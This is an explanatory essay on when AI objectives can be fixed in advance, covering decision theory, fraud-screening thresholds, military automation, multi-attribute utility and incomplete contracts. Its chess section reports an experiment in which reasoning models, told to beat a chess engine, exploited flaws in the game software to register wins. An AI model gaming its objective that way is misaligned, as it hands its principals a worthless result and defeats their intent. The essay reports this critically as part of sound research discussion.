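# Well-specified AI objectives: when goals can be set in advance and when each prediction needs its own judgment

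## Predictions, payoffs and decisions

In artificial intelligence, a well-specified objective is a statement of how good or bad every outcome would be, complete enough and settled early enough for a machine to apply it without a person weighing each case. A bank, for example, can set the value of stopping a fraud and the cost of turning away an honest customer, and its software can then use those figures to approve or refuse millions of card payments. Other objectives are harder to set in advance. A patient may not know what a risky operation would be worth until the test results are in. The subject, which spans economics and computer science, has grown more pressing as machines have become good at prediction, because a prediction alone doesn't settle what anyone should do.

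### The expected-payoff rule

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, breaks a decision into parts. The decision-maker has some *actions* available, such as approving a payment or refusing it. The *state* is the set of facts that matter to the decision and may be uncertain, such as whether the payment is fraudulent. A *prediction* uses the available information to estimate the state, usually as a probability ("a 3% chance of fraud"). A *payoff* is how good or bad it is to take a given action in a given state, so two actions and two states make four payoffs. The *objective*, or utility function, assigns a payoff to every pair of action and state. Payoffs can measure things other than money, and Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples.

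The standard rule for combining these parts is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid s)\, u(x, \theta)$$

Here $X$ is the set of actions, $\theta$ is a possible state, $s$ is the information in hand, $P(\theta \mid s)$ is the prediction and $u(x, \theta)$ is the payoff. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the payoff in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results, then picks the action with the largest total.

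In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea of choosing by expected value to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed averaging the values of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner measure of value that he called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern basis in 1944 by showing that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency requirements (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C) chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem doesn't supply the numbers in that function, so somebody still has to work them out.

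### Prediction and judgment

Most work in decision theory assumes that the "payoff, or utility function, is known," as the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) write in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In that chapter, which they first circulated as a working paper in January 2018, they instead study how a decision-maker comes to know the function. They call the work of finding out *judgment* and assume that it takes time and effort.

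This meaning of judgment is narrower than the everyday one. An experienced investigator who looks at a payment and senses that something is off is making a prediction, because the hunch is about the state of the world. Judgment, in the economists' sense, is working out how much good stopping the payment would do if the hunch were right, and how much harm it would do if the hunch were wrong. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) rename this skill "payoff judgment" to distinguish it from the ability to notice that something could be improved. They also observe that automating a decision requires people to specify the judgment beforehand.

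Agrawal and colleagues read the recent progress in AI as a fall in the cost of prediction. On their account, a machine can estimate the state, but the payoffs depend on a human understanding of the situation. They assume the second claim in their model and defend it by saying that, beyond simple experiments, AI had no way to recover a utility function that resides with humans. Russell is more hopeful that machines can gather evidence about what people want from how they behave. Either way, estimating the state and determining the payoffs remain distinct tasks, since someone or something has to do both.

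In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), published in the same volume, the economist Andrea Prat agrees that almost everyone in economics, computer science and decision science treats payoffs as known, and calls this assumption "highly unrealistic". Prat's example is university admissions. Given enough records of past students, software might predict an applicant's grades fairly well. It is harder to know what a student with high grades is worth to the university over the long run, because that depends on things like whether graduates turn out to be inspiring and ethical people who add to its reputation. Grades are probably related to this long-run value, but nobody is sure how.

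### A card payment, with numbers

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse a payment. If it is certain that the payment is legitimate, it only needs to know that approving is better than refusing, and if it is certain of fraud, it only needs to know that refusing is better. If it is uncertain, it also needs to know how large the payoffs are, because it has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

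The original example has no figures. Suppose the payment is for 100 and the payoffs are these:

| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +2 | −100 |
| Refuse | −5 | 0 |

The 2 is the bank's fee, the 100 is the money it loses to a thief, and the 5 is the annoyance of an honest customer, put into money. Write $p$ for the predicted chance of fraud. Approving has an expected payoff of $2(1-p) - 100p$, and refusing has an expected payoff of $-5(1-p)$. Approving is better when

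$$2 - 102p > -5 + 5p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \tfrac{7}{107} \approx 6.5\%.$$

So the bank should refuse a payment with a 10% chance of fraud, even though it is 90% likely to be legitimate. Elkan likewise points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Now suppose the customer has been with the bank for twenty years and might leave after an embarrassing refusal at a restaurant. The bank puts the cost of wrongly refusing this person at 50. Refusing now has an expected payoff of $-50(1-p)$, and the limit rises to $52/152$, or about 34%. At a 10% chance of fraud, approving still has an expected payoff of −8.2, but refusing has gone from −4.5 to −45, so the bank should approve. The prediction is the same, but the decision changed because someone worked out what the customer was worth to the bank. Improving the fraud model would not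 have provided that information.

Elkan gives the general form of the limit. In terms of payoffs, let $L$ be how much worse it is to refuse a legitimate payment than to approve it, and let $F$ be how much worse it is to approve a fraudulent one than to refuse it. Then

$$p^{*} = \frac{L}{L + F}.$$

In the first case, $L = 2 + 5 = 7$ and $F = 100$. In the second, $L = 52$. Only the ratio of $L$ to $F$ matters, so doubling every payoff doesn't change any decision. This makes the bank's task easier than it looks, since it needs to know only that ratio and not all four payoffs.

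The ratio is still easy to get wrong. Elkan warns against measuring entries from different starting points, and recommends counting every payoff from the decision-maker's position just before the choice. Suppose the estimated loss of 5 from refusing already included the lost fee of 2. The table would then count the fee twice, once as a gain from approving and once as a loss from refusing. Counting it only once makes $L$ equal to 5 and the limit about 4.8%.

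Published versions of the example use different payoffs, which can change the decision. For a payment of size $x$, Elkan uses a gain of $0.02x$ for approving a legitimate payment, a loss of $x$ for approving a fraudulent one, a loss of $20 for refusing a legitimate one, and a gain of $20 for refusing a fraudulent one, since that refusal may prevent further fraud and help to catch the criminal. The scikit-learn tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for a widely used machine-learning library, keeps the first two payoffs but changes the last two to a €5 loss and a €50 gain. It acknowledges that the payoffs of refusals "are not trivial to define". For a payment of 100, the highest acceptable chance of fraud is about 15.5% with Elkan's figures and about 4.5% with the tutorial's. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud would therefore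 be approved under Elkan's payoffs and refused under the tutorial's, though a bank could defend either set.

The payoffs in both versions depend on the purchase amount, so the limit does too. With Elkan's figures, the bank should accept a 40% chance of fraud on a $10 purchase but less than 4% on a $1,000 purchase. The bank sets the formula once and the software fills in each amount, so nobody has to judge purchases individually.

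In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe a system in production at Amazon that helps to decide which orders to pass and which to send for investigation. Their formula includes "friction", the fall in a customer's lifetime value (or the price of a coupon) after a false alarm. With a price of 100, a margin of 2%, a total loss on fraud and free investigations, the formula gives the 6.5% limit above when friction is 5 and the 34% limit when it is 50. They also reject multiplying the price by the chance of fraud and investigating the orders with high scores, because that rule would almost always send an expensive order to an investigator, however good the customer.

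### How an objective reaches a machine

The most direct approach is to write the payoffs as code. A model predicts the chance of fraud, and separate software applies the payoffs to that prediction and picks the action. In the scikit-learn tutorial, the payoffs take only a few lines. Anyone can read them and change the 5 to a 50 without altering the model.

A second way to account for human payoffs is to build them into a model's training, which adjusts the model to reduce a *loss function*, a formula that scores how bad its errors are. If missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers can make the loss 99 times as heavy for a missed case. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in both applications studied, chest X-rays and a standard image-classification test, models did better by the human's own weighted measure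 when engineers trained them without the weights and applied the weights to the predictions afterwards. The paper's explanation is that the loss function determines both which answer the model gives and how much it gains in training from telling cases apart. Heavy weights push all the predictions of pneumonia upwards, which is right for choosing an answer, but they also shrink the gain from telling a doubtful case from a clear one. Elkan (2001) had recommended much the same order of work, learning the probabilities from the data as they stand and then computing the decisions.

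The third route is to train the system to increase a *reward*, a number it receives for its actions. In *From Prediction to Decision*, Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026) used a version of this at U.S. Bank. They first trained a model on simulated card transactions in the ordinary way, then trained it further to raise the expected payoff of its decisions to block or pass each transaction. The payoffs varied with the transaction amount. Past records show which payments were fraudulent, so the payoff of both actions was known for every transaction and the model didn't need to learn by trial and error. In all ten runs, the extra training beat the usual method of applying the payoffs only after training. The gain was about $12 per 1,000 payments screened.

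That looks like a contradiction of Autor and colleagues, but I don't think it is much of one.

Golgoon and colleagues added the payoffs only after ordinary training, with a penalty that kept the model close to its original predictions. In their tests, the common ways of weighting rare frauds more heavily gave worse results than approving every payment.

Golgoon and colleagues also concede that "A deployed cost matrix is always an approximation". They tested their model with the true cost of a wrongful refusal set at anywhere from a quarter to eight times the figure used in training, and it kept its lead throughout. However, they made the test easier by recalculating the limit for each new cost. The result shows that a bank can train on a wrong payoff and recover if it later learns the right one, but a bank that never learns it would keep applying the wrong limit.

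All three routes fit what Russell calls the "standard model" of AI, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Other fields follow the same pattern. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility, and in each case the objective is set from outside before the technical work begins. Russell credits the approach with much of AI's success but concludes that it is "a mistake" as a general design for machines that act in the real world, where people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly. He would keep it as a special case, for machines whose scope of action is narrow enough for people to do so.

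## The two conditions for a well-specified objective

An objective is well specified when it meets two conditions. People can state a payoff for every situation the machine may meet (the *completeness condition*), and they can settle those payoffs before the predictions arrive (the *advance condition*). They can then leave the machine to apply the objective on its own. The bank's payoffs for card payments nearly meet both conditions.

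### Completeness

In the notation of the expected-payoff rule, the completeness condition requires $u(x, \theta)$ to have a value for every action $x$ the machine can take and every state $\theta$ it may encounter. Each value must be in a form a computer can use and must reflect everything the owners care about in that situation. A formula can supply these values, like the one that covers the bank's payments of every size.

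Whether an objective is complete depends on what the machine can do. Software that can only approve or refuse a payment has two actions. If the bank also let it phone customers, freeze accounts and offer loans, the bank would have far more payoffs to specify, even though the bank's values had not changed.

"Completeness" has a different meaning in decision theory, where it requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. This is one of the consistency requirements behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that economists who equate preferences with choices get this automatically, since someone who has to choose will choose something. The requirement is more doubtful if a preference is a judgment about which option is better. Someone may have no view on whether a year in Rome is better than a promotion,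 and then there is no payoff to write down. But complete preferences aren't enough to meet the completeness condition for a well-specified objective. A chef may always know which of two sauces is better after tasting them and still be unable to write a formula that a machine could apply to the next sauce.

### Payoffs that still hold when the machine acts

The advance condition is about time. Let $u_0$ be the payoffs that the owners fix beforehand, and let $u_1$ be the payoffs they would give, after thinking it through, at the moment the machine acts. For the situations the owners have covered, the condition holds if both sets of payoffs lead to the same choice whatever the prediction turns out to be:

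$$\arg\max_{x} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid s)\, u_0(x, \theta) \;=\; \arg\max_{x} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid s)\, u_1(x, \theta)$$

Payoffs can change without breaking this condition. A florist loses more from a late delivery on 14 February than on 15 February, but knows this in January and can write down both losses, with the date as part of the state. The condition fails only when the owners can't foresee a change or haven't yet worked out the payoffs.

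An objective can be complete and still fail the advance condition. Suppose a couple want software to bid on one of three houses at midnight, when a surveyor's estimates of the roofs come in. Each roof is either sound or rotten, so there are six payoffs. The couple could give all six after visiting the houses, but they won't visit until next week, after the software has to bid.

Conversely, an objective can have gaps even when its stated payoffs hold up over time. Suppose the owner of a robot mower decided years ago how much a cut lawn is worth and how bad it is to mow the tulips, and has never had reason to change either figure. The owner still didn't think of hedgehogs, and couldn't list everything else that might turn up in the grass.

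In principle, a full enough table would make timing irrelevant, because the state could include anything that might alter a payoff. If the couple could list every impression a house might make on them and put a price on each, they could bid without a visit. In practice, they find out what they want by visiting. This is why Agrawal and colleagues treat judgment as work that takes time, and why it matters whether people can do that work before the machine has to act.

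### One judgment for many cases

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Avi Goldfarb, one of the three economists who gave judgment its narrow meaning, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why the timing of judgment matters so much for automation. As predictions get cheaper, people make more of them, and someone has to decide on the payoffs for each one. If people can define precisely when the machine should take each action, one judgment can cover many cases, and the task can be automated. If they can't, each new prediction needs its own judgment.

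Cheaper prediction therefore increases the need for judgment in some organisations but not in others. A bank that has set its payoffs in advance can screen ten times as many payments without any extra judgment, but a lender whose officers weigh each application needs ten times as much judgment to handle ten times as many applications. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect power to shift towards an organisation's leaders when judgment can be specified in advance, and towards the people who see the cases when it can't. They find both patterns in health care, where some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment and others don't.

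Their definition covers actions but not payoffs, which matter when the machine is uncertain which case it faces. Lindsay, writing alone in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), puts the definition as an if-then rule and argues that full automation may be feasible if people can specify the rule in advance and have plenty of data to tell whether the "if" part is true. "If the payment is fraudulent, refuse it" is such a rule, but it doesn't settle what to do with a payment that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The bank could write "refuse above 6.5%" instead, but it would have to calculate that threshold from the payoffs and recalculate it whenever they change. A list of actions is enough when the machine can tell which case it is in, but otherwise somebody has to specify how large the payoffs are.

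Data and judgment can each be good or bad independently, so Goldfarb and Lindsay arrange military tasks in a table:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

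Logistics and administration are best suited to automation because peacetime bureaucracy has already given them structure. Targeting is dangerous to automate because a weapon with a precise goal may still fire on civilians or friendly troops if the data behind its predictions are thin or unreliable. In intelligence work the data are plentiful, but people have to notice when a change in the mission has made the data irrelevant, so Goldfarb and Lindsay would have machines support decisions that people make. They leave strategy and command to people.

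The table is economic reasoning with examples, and its authors didn't measure how machines and people perform in each box. "Human advantage" is also only a comparison, so people can have the advantage over machines at strategy and still be bad at it. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, a short companion to their later research, points out that almost everyone overestimated Russia and underestimated Ukraine using the best assessments available.

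### Does everyone have to agree?

Goldfarb and Lindsay also consider whether people agree on a judgment. In their 2020 essay, they warn that strained alliances, or poor relations between politicians and soldiers, make consensus harder to reach. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that "quality data and clear judgment" become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, and they expect both to be scarcer in war. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, described judgments about objectives and values in war as "inherently controversial" in its summary of the article. By 2023, Lindsay was writing of "clear consensual judgment", which makes agreement part of the requirement.

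A well-specified objective doesn't require agreement. A chief executive can write complete and lasting payoffs that half the staff dislike. But disagreement can undermine either condition. If two ministries share control of a machine and value the same outcome differently, the objective has two candidate payoffs and no rule for choosing between them, so it is incomplete until someone settles the matter. If one ministry wins the argument and the other reopens it a month later, the payoffs may not last until the machine acts. Lindsay observes that military goals are in practice "ambiguous, contested, and evolving". Ambiguous goals are a problem for completeness, evolving goals are a problem for the advance condition, and contested goals can cause either problem.

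Not every disagreement about payoffs matters, however. Suppose a bank's fraud team puts the cost of wrongly refusing a certain customer at 5, and the customer-service team puts it at 50. With the bank's other figures, the fraud team would refuse a payment of 100 if the chance of fraud were above 6.5%, and the customer-service team would refuse it above 34%. Both would approve a payment at 2% and refuse one at 60%, so they need to settle their argument only for payments between the two limits. A model that separates fraud from honest spending more sharply can leave fewer payments in that range.

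*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* also lists eight conditions for suitable machine-learning tasks, which Lindsay takes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One of them, clear feedback with definable goals and metrics, is close to the completeness condition. Another is that the thing the machine learns shouldn't change quickly. This is mostly about prediction, though it resembles the advance condition. For example, fraudsters may change their methods every week and ruin a bank's model, but a theft of 100 still costs 100.

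### Three things a well-specified objective is not

A mistake caused by a bad prediction is easy to blame on the objective. Lindsay retells a case from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the software. The designers knew roughly what they wanted, which was to hit the missiles and ignore the decoys. But they couldn't know what either would look like, because the enemy could change them on the day of battle. They also couldn't test the system in realistic conditions beforehand. Defining the payoffs more clearly wouldn't have helped them identify the decoys.

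Parnas also couldn't imagine a convincing proof that even a small part of the software was correct. He added that he wouldn't know what such a proof meant, because nobody could specify the requirements. A proof of correctness compares a program with a statement of what it should do, so the proof's value depends on the quality of that statement.

A well-specified objective also doesn't have to be morally good. A gang that sends out ransom demands by computer may care only about money. It can put a monetary value on every outcome in advance, and its software can apply those values to thousands of victims. "Relieve suffering" is a far better goal, but it is much less well specified. Completeness is relative to what the owners care about, so a factory's objective can be complete even though it ignores the smoke over a neighbouring town. It makes sense to call that objective complete because an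 engineer couldn't fix it by asking the owners more carefully what they want, though a fine for pollution might give them a reason to want something else.

The third confusion is between the goal that people give a machine and the goal it goes on to pursue. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. In their notation, $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the loss of a model $f$ over all the cases it will meet in use, with any other terms in the objective included. The assumption is that the trained model $f_{\hat{\theta}}$ has the lowest loss that any function could have:

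$$f_{\hat{\theta}} \in \arg\min_{f} \mathcal{L}(f)$$

They argue that this is almost certainly false for any real system, and attribute the shortfall to three kinds of error. *Approximation error* arises because a model of limited size can't represent every function. *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the cases the model will be used on. For instance, a vision model trained mostly on images of insects among leaves may learn to associate foliage with insects, and fail to recognise an insect against an unusual background. *Optimisation error* arises because training stops before reaching the best possible fit to the data.

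The paper treats all three parts as never negative, which isn't quite right. Stopping training early can produce a model that does better on new cases than the exact best fit to the training data, which makes the optimisation error negative. The sum still can't be negative, because no model beats the best one. The main conclusion, that a perfect objective doesn't guarantee a machine that follows it perfectly, therefore stands. But the argument doesn't show that the shortfall is large. A fraud model that misses the ideal by a few cents per thousand payments also violates the assumption, though the difference would be too small to matter to a bank.

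How much this matters in practice depends on how engineers implement the objective. If separate software applies the payoffs to the predictions, it will follow them exactly, so imperfect training can do harm only through the predictions. But if engineers train a system to choose actions for reward, the choices themselves may depart from the objective.

Maier and colleagues treat misspecification, the gap between what the developer wants and what the objective states, as a problem that would remain even if training were perfect. They consider it inevitable because human preferences are vague and depend on context. They are writing about general-purpose systems, where the claim is much more convincing than it is for a program with two actions.

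### Chess

Chess is one of the clearest examples of a well-specified objective. The rules fix the value of a win, a draw and a loss before the game starts, and every finished game is one of the three. Strong players disagree about whether to give up a bishop for an attack, but they are disagreeing about how the game will probably end, not about how much each result is worth.

The objective stays complete only while the machine's actions are chess moves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the simulated chessboard as an example of an artificially defined environment, and argues that the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective becomes unworkable outside such environments. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told recent reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. After inferring that the engine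 was too strong to beat legally, the models often exploited flaws in the software around the game to register a win.

"Win" was a complete objective for a program that could only move pieces, but not for a system that could also interfere with the software, because the instruction omitted the obvious fact that a win obtained that way was worthless to the people who had asked for it.

### A warehouse

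Goldfarb and Lindsay's choice of logistics as a good candidate for automation makes sense, partly because contracts specify much of the objective. Suppose a lorry is due to leave a warehouse and one pallet hasn't arrived. The contract sets a penalty of 200 if the pallet goes out late, and holding the lorry for an hour costs 90 in overtime. If $p$ is the chance that the pallet turns up within the hour, the expected payoff is $-90 - 200(1-p)$ for holding the lorry and $-200$ for letting it go. Holding the lorry is better when $p$ is above 45%. A manager can set this rule once, and the software can apply it to every lorry for the length of the contract.

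Suppose that the pallet holds oxygen for a hospital cut off by a flood, and that the contract has the usual penalty of 200. If the pallet had a 30% chance of arriving in time, the software would send the lorry away. If the manager heard about the hospital, he or she might put the harm of a late delivery at 5,000, and waiting would then be worthwhile at any chance above 1.8%. The standard payoffs were sound for ordinary days, but they left out a situation that the warehouse could face and that nobody had thought to put in the contract.

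A company can also make its objective complete by controlling what the machine will encounter. In Georgia Tech's account of the 2022 article, the mining company Rio Tinto runs self-driving trucks with little human intervention because data is abundant and traffic is predictable. The exceptions are road closures and obstacles, which the company can keep rare on a private mine.

### Driving on public roads

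Public roads are less orderly, and the older literature on them is out of date. Lindsay wrote in 2023 that ride services could automate routes and billing but still needed a human driver's judgment in crowded surroundings. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, and according to the company's own safety analyses, they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

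That record doesn't mean the cars' objective is complete, because a car whose objective has gaps can still be much safer than a human driver if the gaps seldom matter.

Suppose several driverless cars enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and one of them tries to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

The behaviour of those cars alone can't show whether they have the wrong payoffs or made the wrong predictions. Suppose a car estimates a probability $p$ that the road ahead is closed, and must drive on or stop. Let $L$ be how much worse it is to stop on an open freeway than to drive on, since a sudden stop can cause a crash. Let $F$ be how much worse it is to drive into a closure than to stop. As with card payments, the car drives on whenever $p$ is below $L/(L + F)$. With $L = 5$ and $F = 95$, the limit is 5%. A car that looks at a row of cones and estimates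 a 3% chance of a closure will drive on because of a bad prediction. If the engineers had carelessly set both $L$ and $F$ at 50, the limit would be 50%, and a car that correctly estimated a 40% chance of a closure would drive on because of bad payoffs. To tell the two mistakes apart, engineers would need to compare the car's own estimate with how often scenes like that one turn out to be real closures. A system that goes straight from camera images to steering may not produce such an estimate.

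The car that tries to get around the patrol cars may also have detected them without recognising that the police are blocking the road on purpose. If its software has a category for that situation but gave it too low a probability, the prediction is at fault. If it has no such category, it can't assign the situation a probability or a payoff, so both the prediction and the payoffs are at fault. Alternatively, the engineers may have specified everything correctly, but training produced a system that doesn't follow the specification, which is the gap that Maier and colleagues describe.

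Whatever the cause, the payoff is easy to specify, since almost anyone would say in advance that a car shouldn't drive into a closed road. A mistake like this would therefore be poor evidence that people can't specify what they want from a driverless car. Better evidence comes from decisions that few people have ever put figures on, such as how much to delay passengers for a slightly smaller risk to a cyclist, or whether to cross a solid line to make room for an ambulance.

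## Why payoffs are hard to state for every situation

The trade-off between passengers' time and a cyclist's safety is one of many that a machine's owners may have to settle. Stating payoffs for them all is hard because there are so many, thinking takes time, the values involved don't fit on one scale, and more than one person's interests are at stake.

### Five million payoffs

Suppose a hospital wants software to choose among five treatments, and twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient affect how good each treatment would be, such as whether the patient lives alone, is deaf or is pregnant. Twenty such facts can combine in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ ways, so five treatments need 5,242,880 payoffs. A doctor who set one payoff every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need a little over seven years to finish, and a twenty-first fact would double that time.

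Nobody has to fill in such a table by hand if the entries follow a pattern. The simplest pattern is an *additive rule*:

$$u(x, \theta) = b_x + \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_{x,i}\,\theta_i$$

Here $b_x$ is the payoff of treatment $x$ for a patient whose twenty answers are all "no", $\theta_i$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ is "yes" and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_{x,i}$ is the amount that a "yes" to question $i$ adds to or subtracts from the payoff. For five treatments, a committee would have to set 100 weights and five starting values $b_x$, which it could agree on in a few afternoons.

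The saving assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that each one changes the payoff by the same amount whatever the others are. Suppose one of the treatments removes an eye with a tumour. For most patients the payoff is 60, compared with leaving the tumour alone. For a patient who is already blind in the other eye it is 10, because the operation causes total blindness. For a deaf patient with two working eyes it is 55. These three cases fix the starting value at 60 and the two weights at −50 and −5. The rule therefore gives a payoff of 5 for a patient who is both deaf and blind in the other eye, so the software recommends the operation. But this patient talks to people by signing and lip-reading, and would lose nearly all conversation. The patient might put the payoff at −60, in which case no choice of weights gives the right payoff for all four patients.

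Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard text on such problems, deals with attributes of outcomes, such as how well a person can see and hear afterwards. A simple way to test whether an additive rule fits a patient's values is to offer them a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, the patient loses both sight and hearing on heads and neither on tails. In the second, the patient loses sight on heads and hearing on tails. Both tosses carry a 50% chance of blindness and a 50% chance of deafness, so an additive rule must score them equally. If the patient prefers the second toss, an additive rule can't represent their values.

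Keeney had earlier defined a weaker condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if a person's ranking of gambles over the first stays the same whatever the fixed level of the second. A patient might meet this condition and still dread losing both senses. With sight $s$ and hearing $h$ each scored from 0 to 1, the patient's utility could be

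$$u = 0.7s + 0.6h - 0.3sh$$

Losing sight then lowers a hearing person's utility by 0.4 and a deaf person's by 0.7. The last term captures this interaction and adds only one number to the formula. The additive rule is the special case where that term is zero. In *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, lectures that draw on Keeney and Raiffa's book, Panchal teaches engineers to check which independence conditions hold because they determine what form the function can take.

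Health researchers have used this method on a large scale. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 scores a person's health on eight attributes, including vision, hearing, pain and emotion, with five or six levels for each. That makes at least 390,625 possible states of health. *Multiattribute and single-attribute utility functions for the health utilities index mark 3* (2002) covers all of them with one function for each attribute and another that combines the eight. The researchers based these functions on surveys of the public's preferences.

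So the number of situations alone is rarely a decisive obstacle. If the hospital let every pair of its twenty facts interact, it would need 190 extra weights for each treatment, or 950 in all, still a tiny fraction of five million. The difficulty is knowing which interactions to include. The deaf patient's case is obvious once somebody mentions it, but a committee that hasn't thought of it has no reason to add a term for it, and can't check a million profiles to find out what it has missed.

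### The cost of thinking ahead

Even a short list of payoffs takes time to work out, and some of that time would be wasted. A 2009 model by the economists Patrick Bolton and Antoine Faure-Grimaud inspired Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model of judgment. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, working out a payoff in the 2009 model is a thought experiment that takes time, so a perfectly rational decision-maker may choose not to think through a complete plan.

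Suppose the hospital's committee would need time worth 500 to work out the payoffs for an unusual kind of patient, and having the right payoffs would improve the decision for such a patient by 2,000. If there is a 1% chance that one will appear while the software is in use, the expected gain from doing this work in advance is only 20, so the committee should leave the case out. But if such a patient does appear, the gain is 2,000 for the same 500 worth of time, so somebody should work out the payoffs then.

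The large number of situations makes this worse. Agrawal and colleagues observe that each situation tends to become less likely as the number of possible situations grows. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year can see at most 1% of the million profiles in a year, so for most profiles the expected gain from thinking about them in advance is close to zero.

Economists know the same problem from contracts. Agrawal and colleagues quote Jean Tirole, who points out that a buyer and a seller could easily foresee a rise in the price of oil and tie their own price to it, but may never think to do so. Tirole calls such an event "foreseeable (perhaps at a prohibitively high cost), but not necessarily foreseen". The parties may also leave out an event deliberately because it is too unlikely to be worth the effort. Either way, they sign an *incomplete contract*, one that doesn't specify what should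 happen in some situations.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied this idea to AI in 2018 in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A machine's objective resembles a contract between the machine and its owner, and it has gaps for much the same reasons. An important difference is that people can draw on a lot outside the document to fill gaps in their contracts. A court can consider what the parties evidently meant, or read in a term that the law implies in every sale. A carrier knows from the customs of the trade how to handle fruit, even if the contract never mentions bruising. Most people would also check with the other party before doing something outrageous that the contract allowed.

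A coded objective has none of this unless somebody builds it in. If the formula has no term for bruised fruit, the software treats bruising as worth zero rather than stopping at the gap. This can do a great deal of harm when the machine is good at maximising the remaining terms. Contract disputes also tend to come to light one at a time, whereas software can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone complains.

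The best argument for allowing gaps in an objective is that most of them don't matter much. An objective that omits only rare or trivial situations may be the best one people could have written, and they can give the machine a safe default for those situations, such as stopping and calling someone. Employment contracts are a little like this. Following the economist Herbert Simon, Agrawal and colleagues note that these contracts often settle who has the right to decide instead of specifying what a worker should do in each circumstance. They also expect better prediction to make some contracts more complete, because planning for an event is more worthwhile when a machine can reliably detect it.

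I find this defence convincing for gaps that people have chosen to leave, but weaker for the others. The calculation in favour of skipping the unusual patient used a stake of 2,000. If the stake had been a million, the same 1% chance would have justified the 500 many times over. But the committee has to think about the patient at least briefly to estimate the stake, and it can't do that for a kind of patient nobody has thought of. A safe default has a similar weakness, because the machine has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar before it can stop.

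### Options on a par

More time to think would be no help if there were no number to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued for more than twenty years that some choices are like this. One example in Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) is a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Suppose the only question is which would hurt less. Chang's *small improvement argument* then runs as follows, with an hour's less pain as the improvement:

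1. The patient judges that the week of pain is neither better nor worse than the year of headaches.
2. A week of pain with one hour taken off is better than the original week.
3. The shortened week still isn't better than the year of headaches.
4. The original week and the year therefore can't be equally good. If they were, anything better than the week would also be better than the year.
5. So neither option is better than the other, and they aren't equal either.

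If these judgments are correct, no utility function can represent them. If the week and the year had unequal payoffs, one would be better, which contradicts the first premise. If they had equal payoffs, the shortened week would have a higher payoff than the year, which contradicts the third premise.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that such options can be compared, though many philosophers conclude that they can't. Its example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. Now imagine a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each very slightly less creative than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that one tiny improvement could make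 two comparable people impossible to compare. If it couldn't, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Chang calls the relation between Mozart and Michelangelo *parity*. Two things on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either one.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this second argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet nobody would call a single grain a heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" is vague, and Elson argues that "comparable" is vague too. Chang anticipated this objection and replied that two things either are comparable or aren't, with no degrees in between, but Elson thinks the reply fails.

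Someone who has to write down payoffs doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the small improvement argument is a problem for a utility function whether the options are on a par or can't be compared at all. It would matter more if "better" were vague, because the owners of a machine could then reasonably draw a sharp line through the unclear cases, much as the law sets an exact age for adulthood although people mature gradually.

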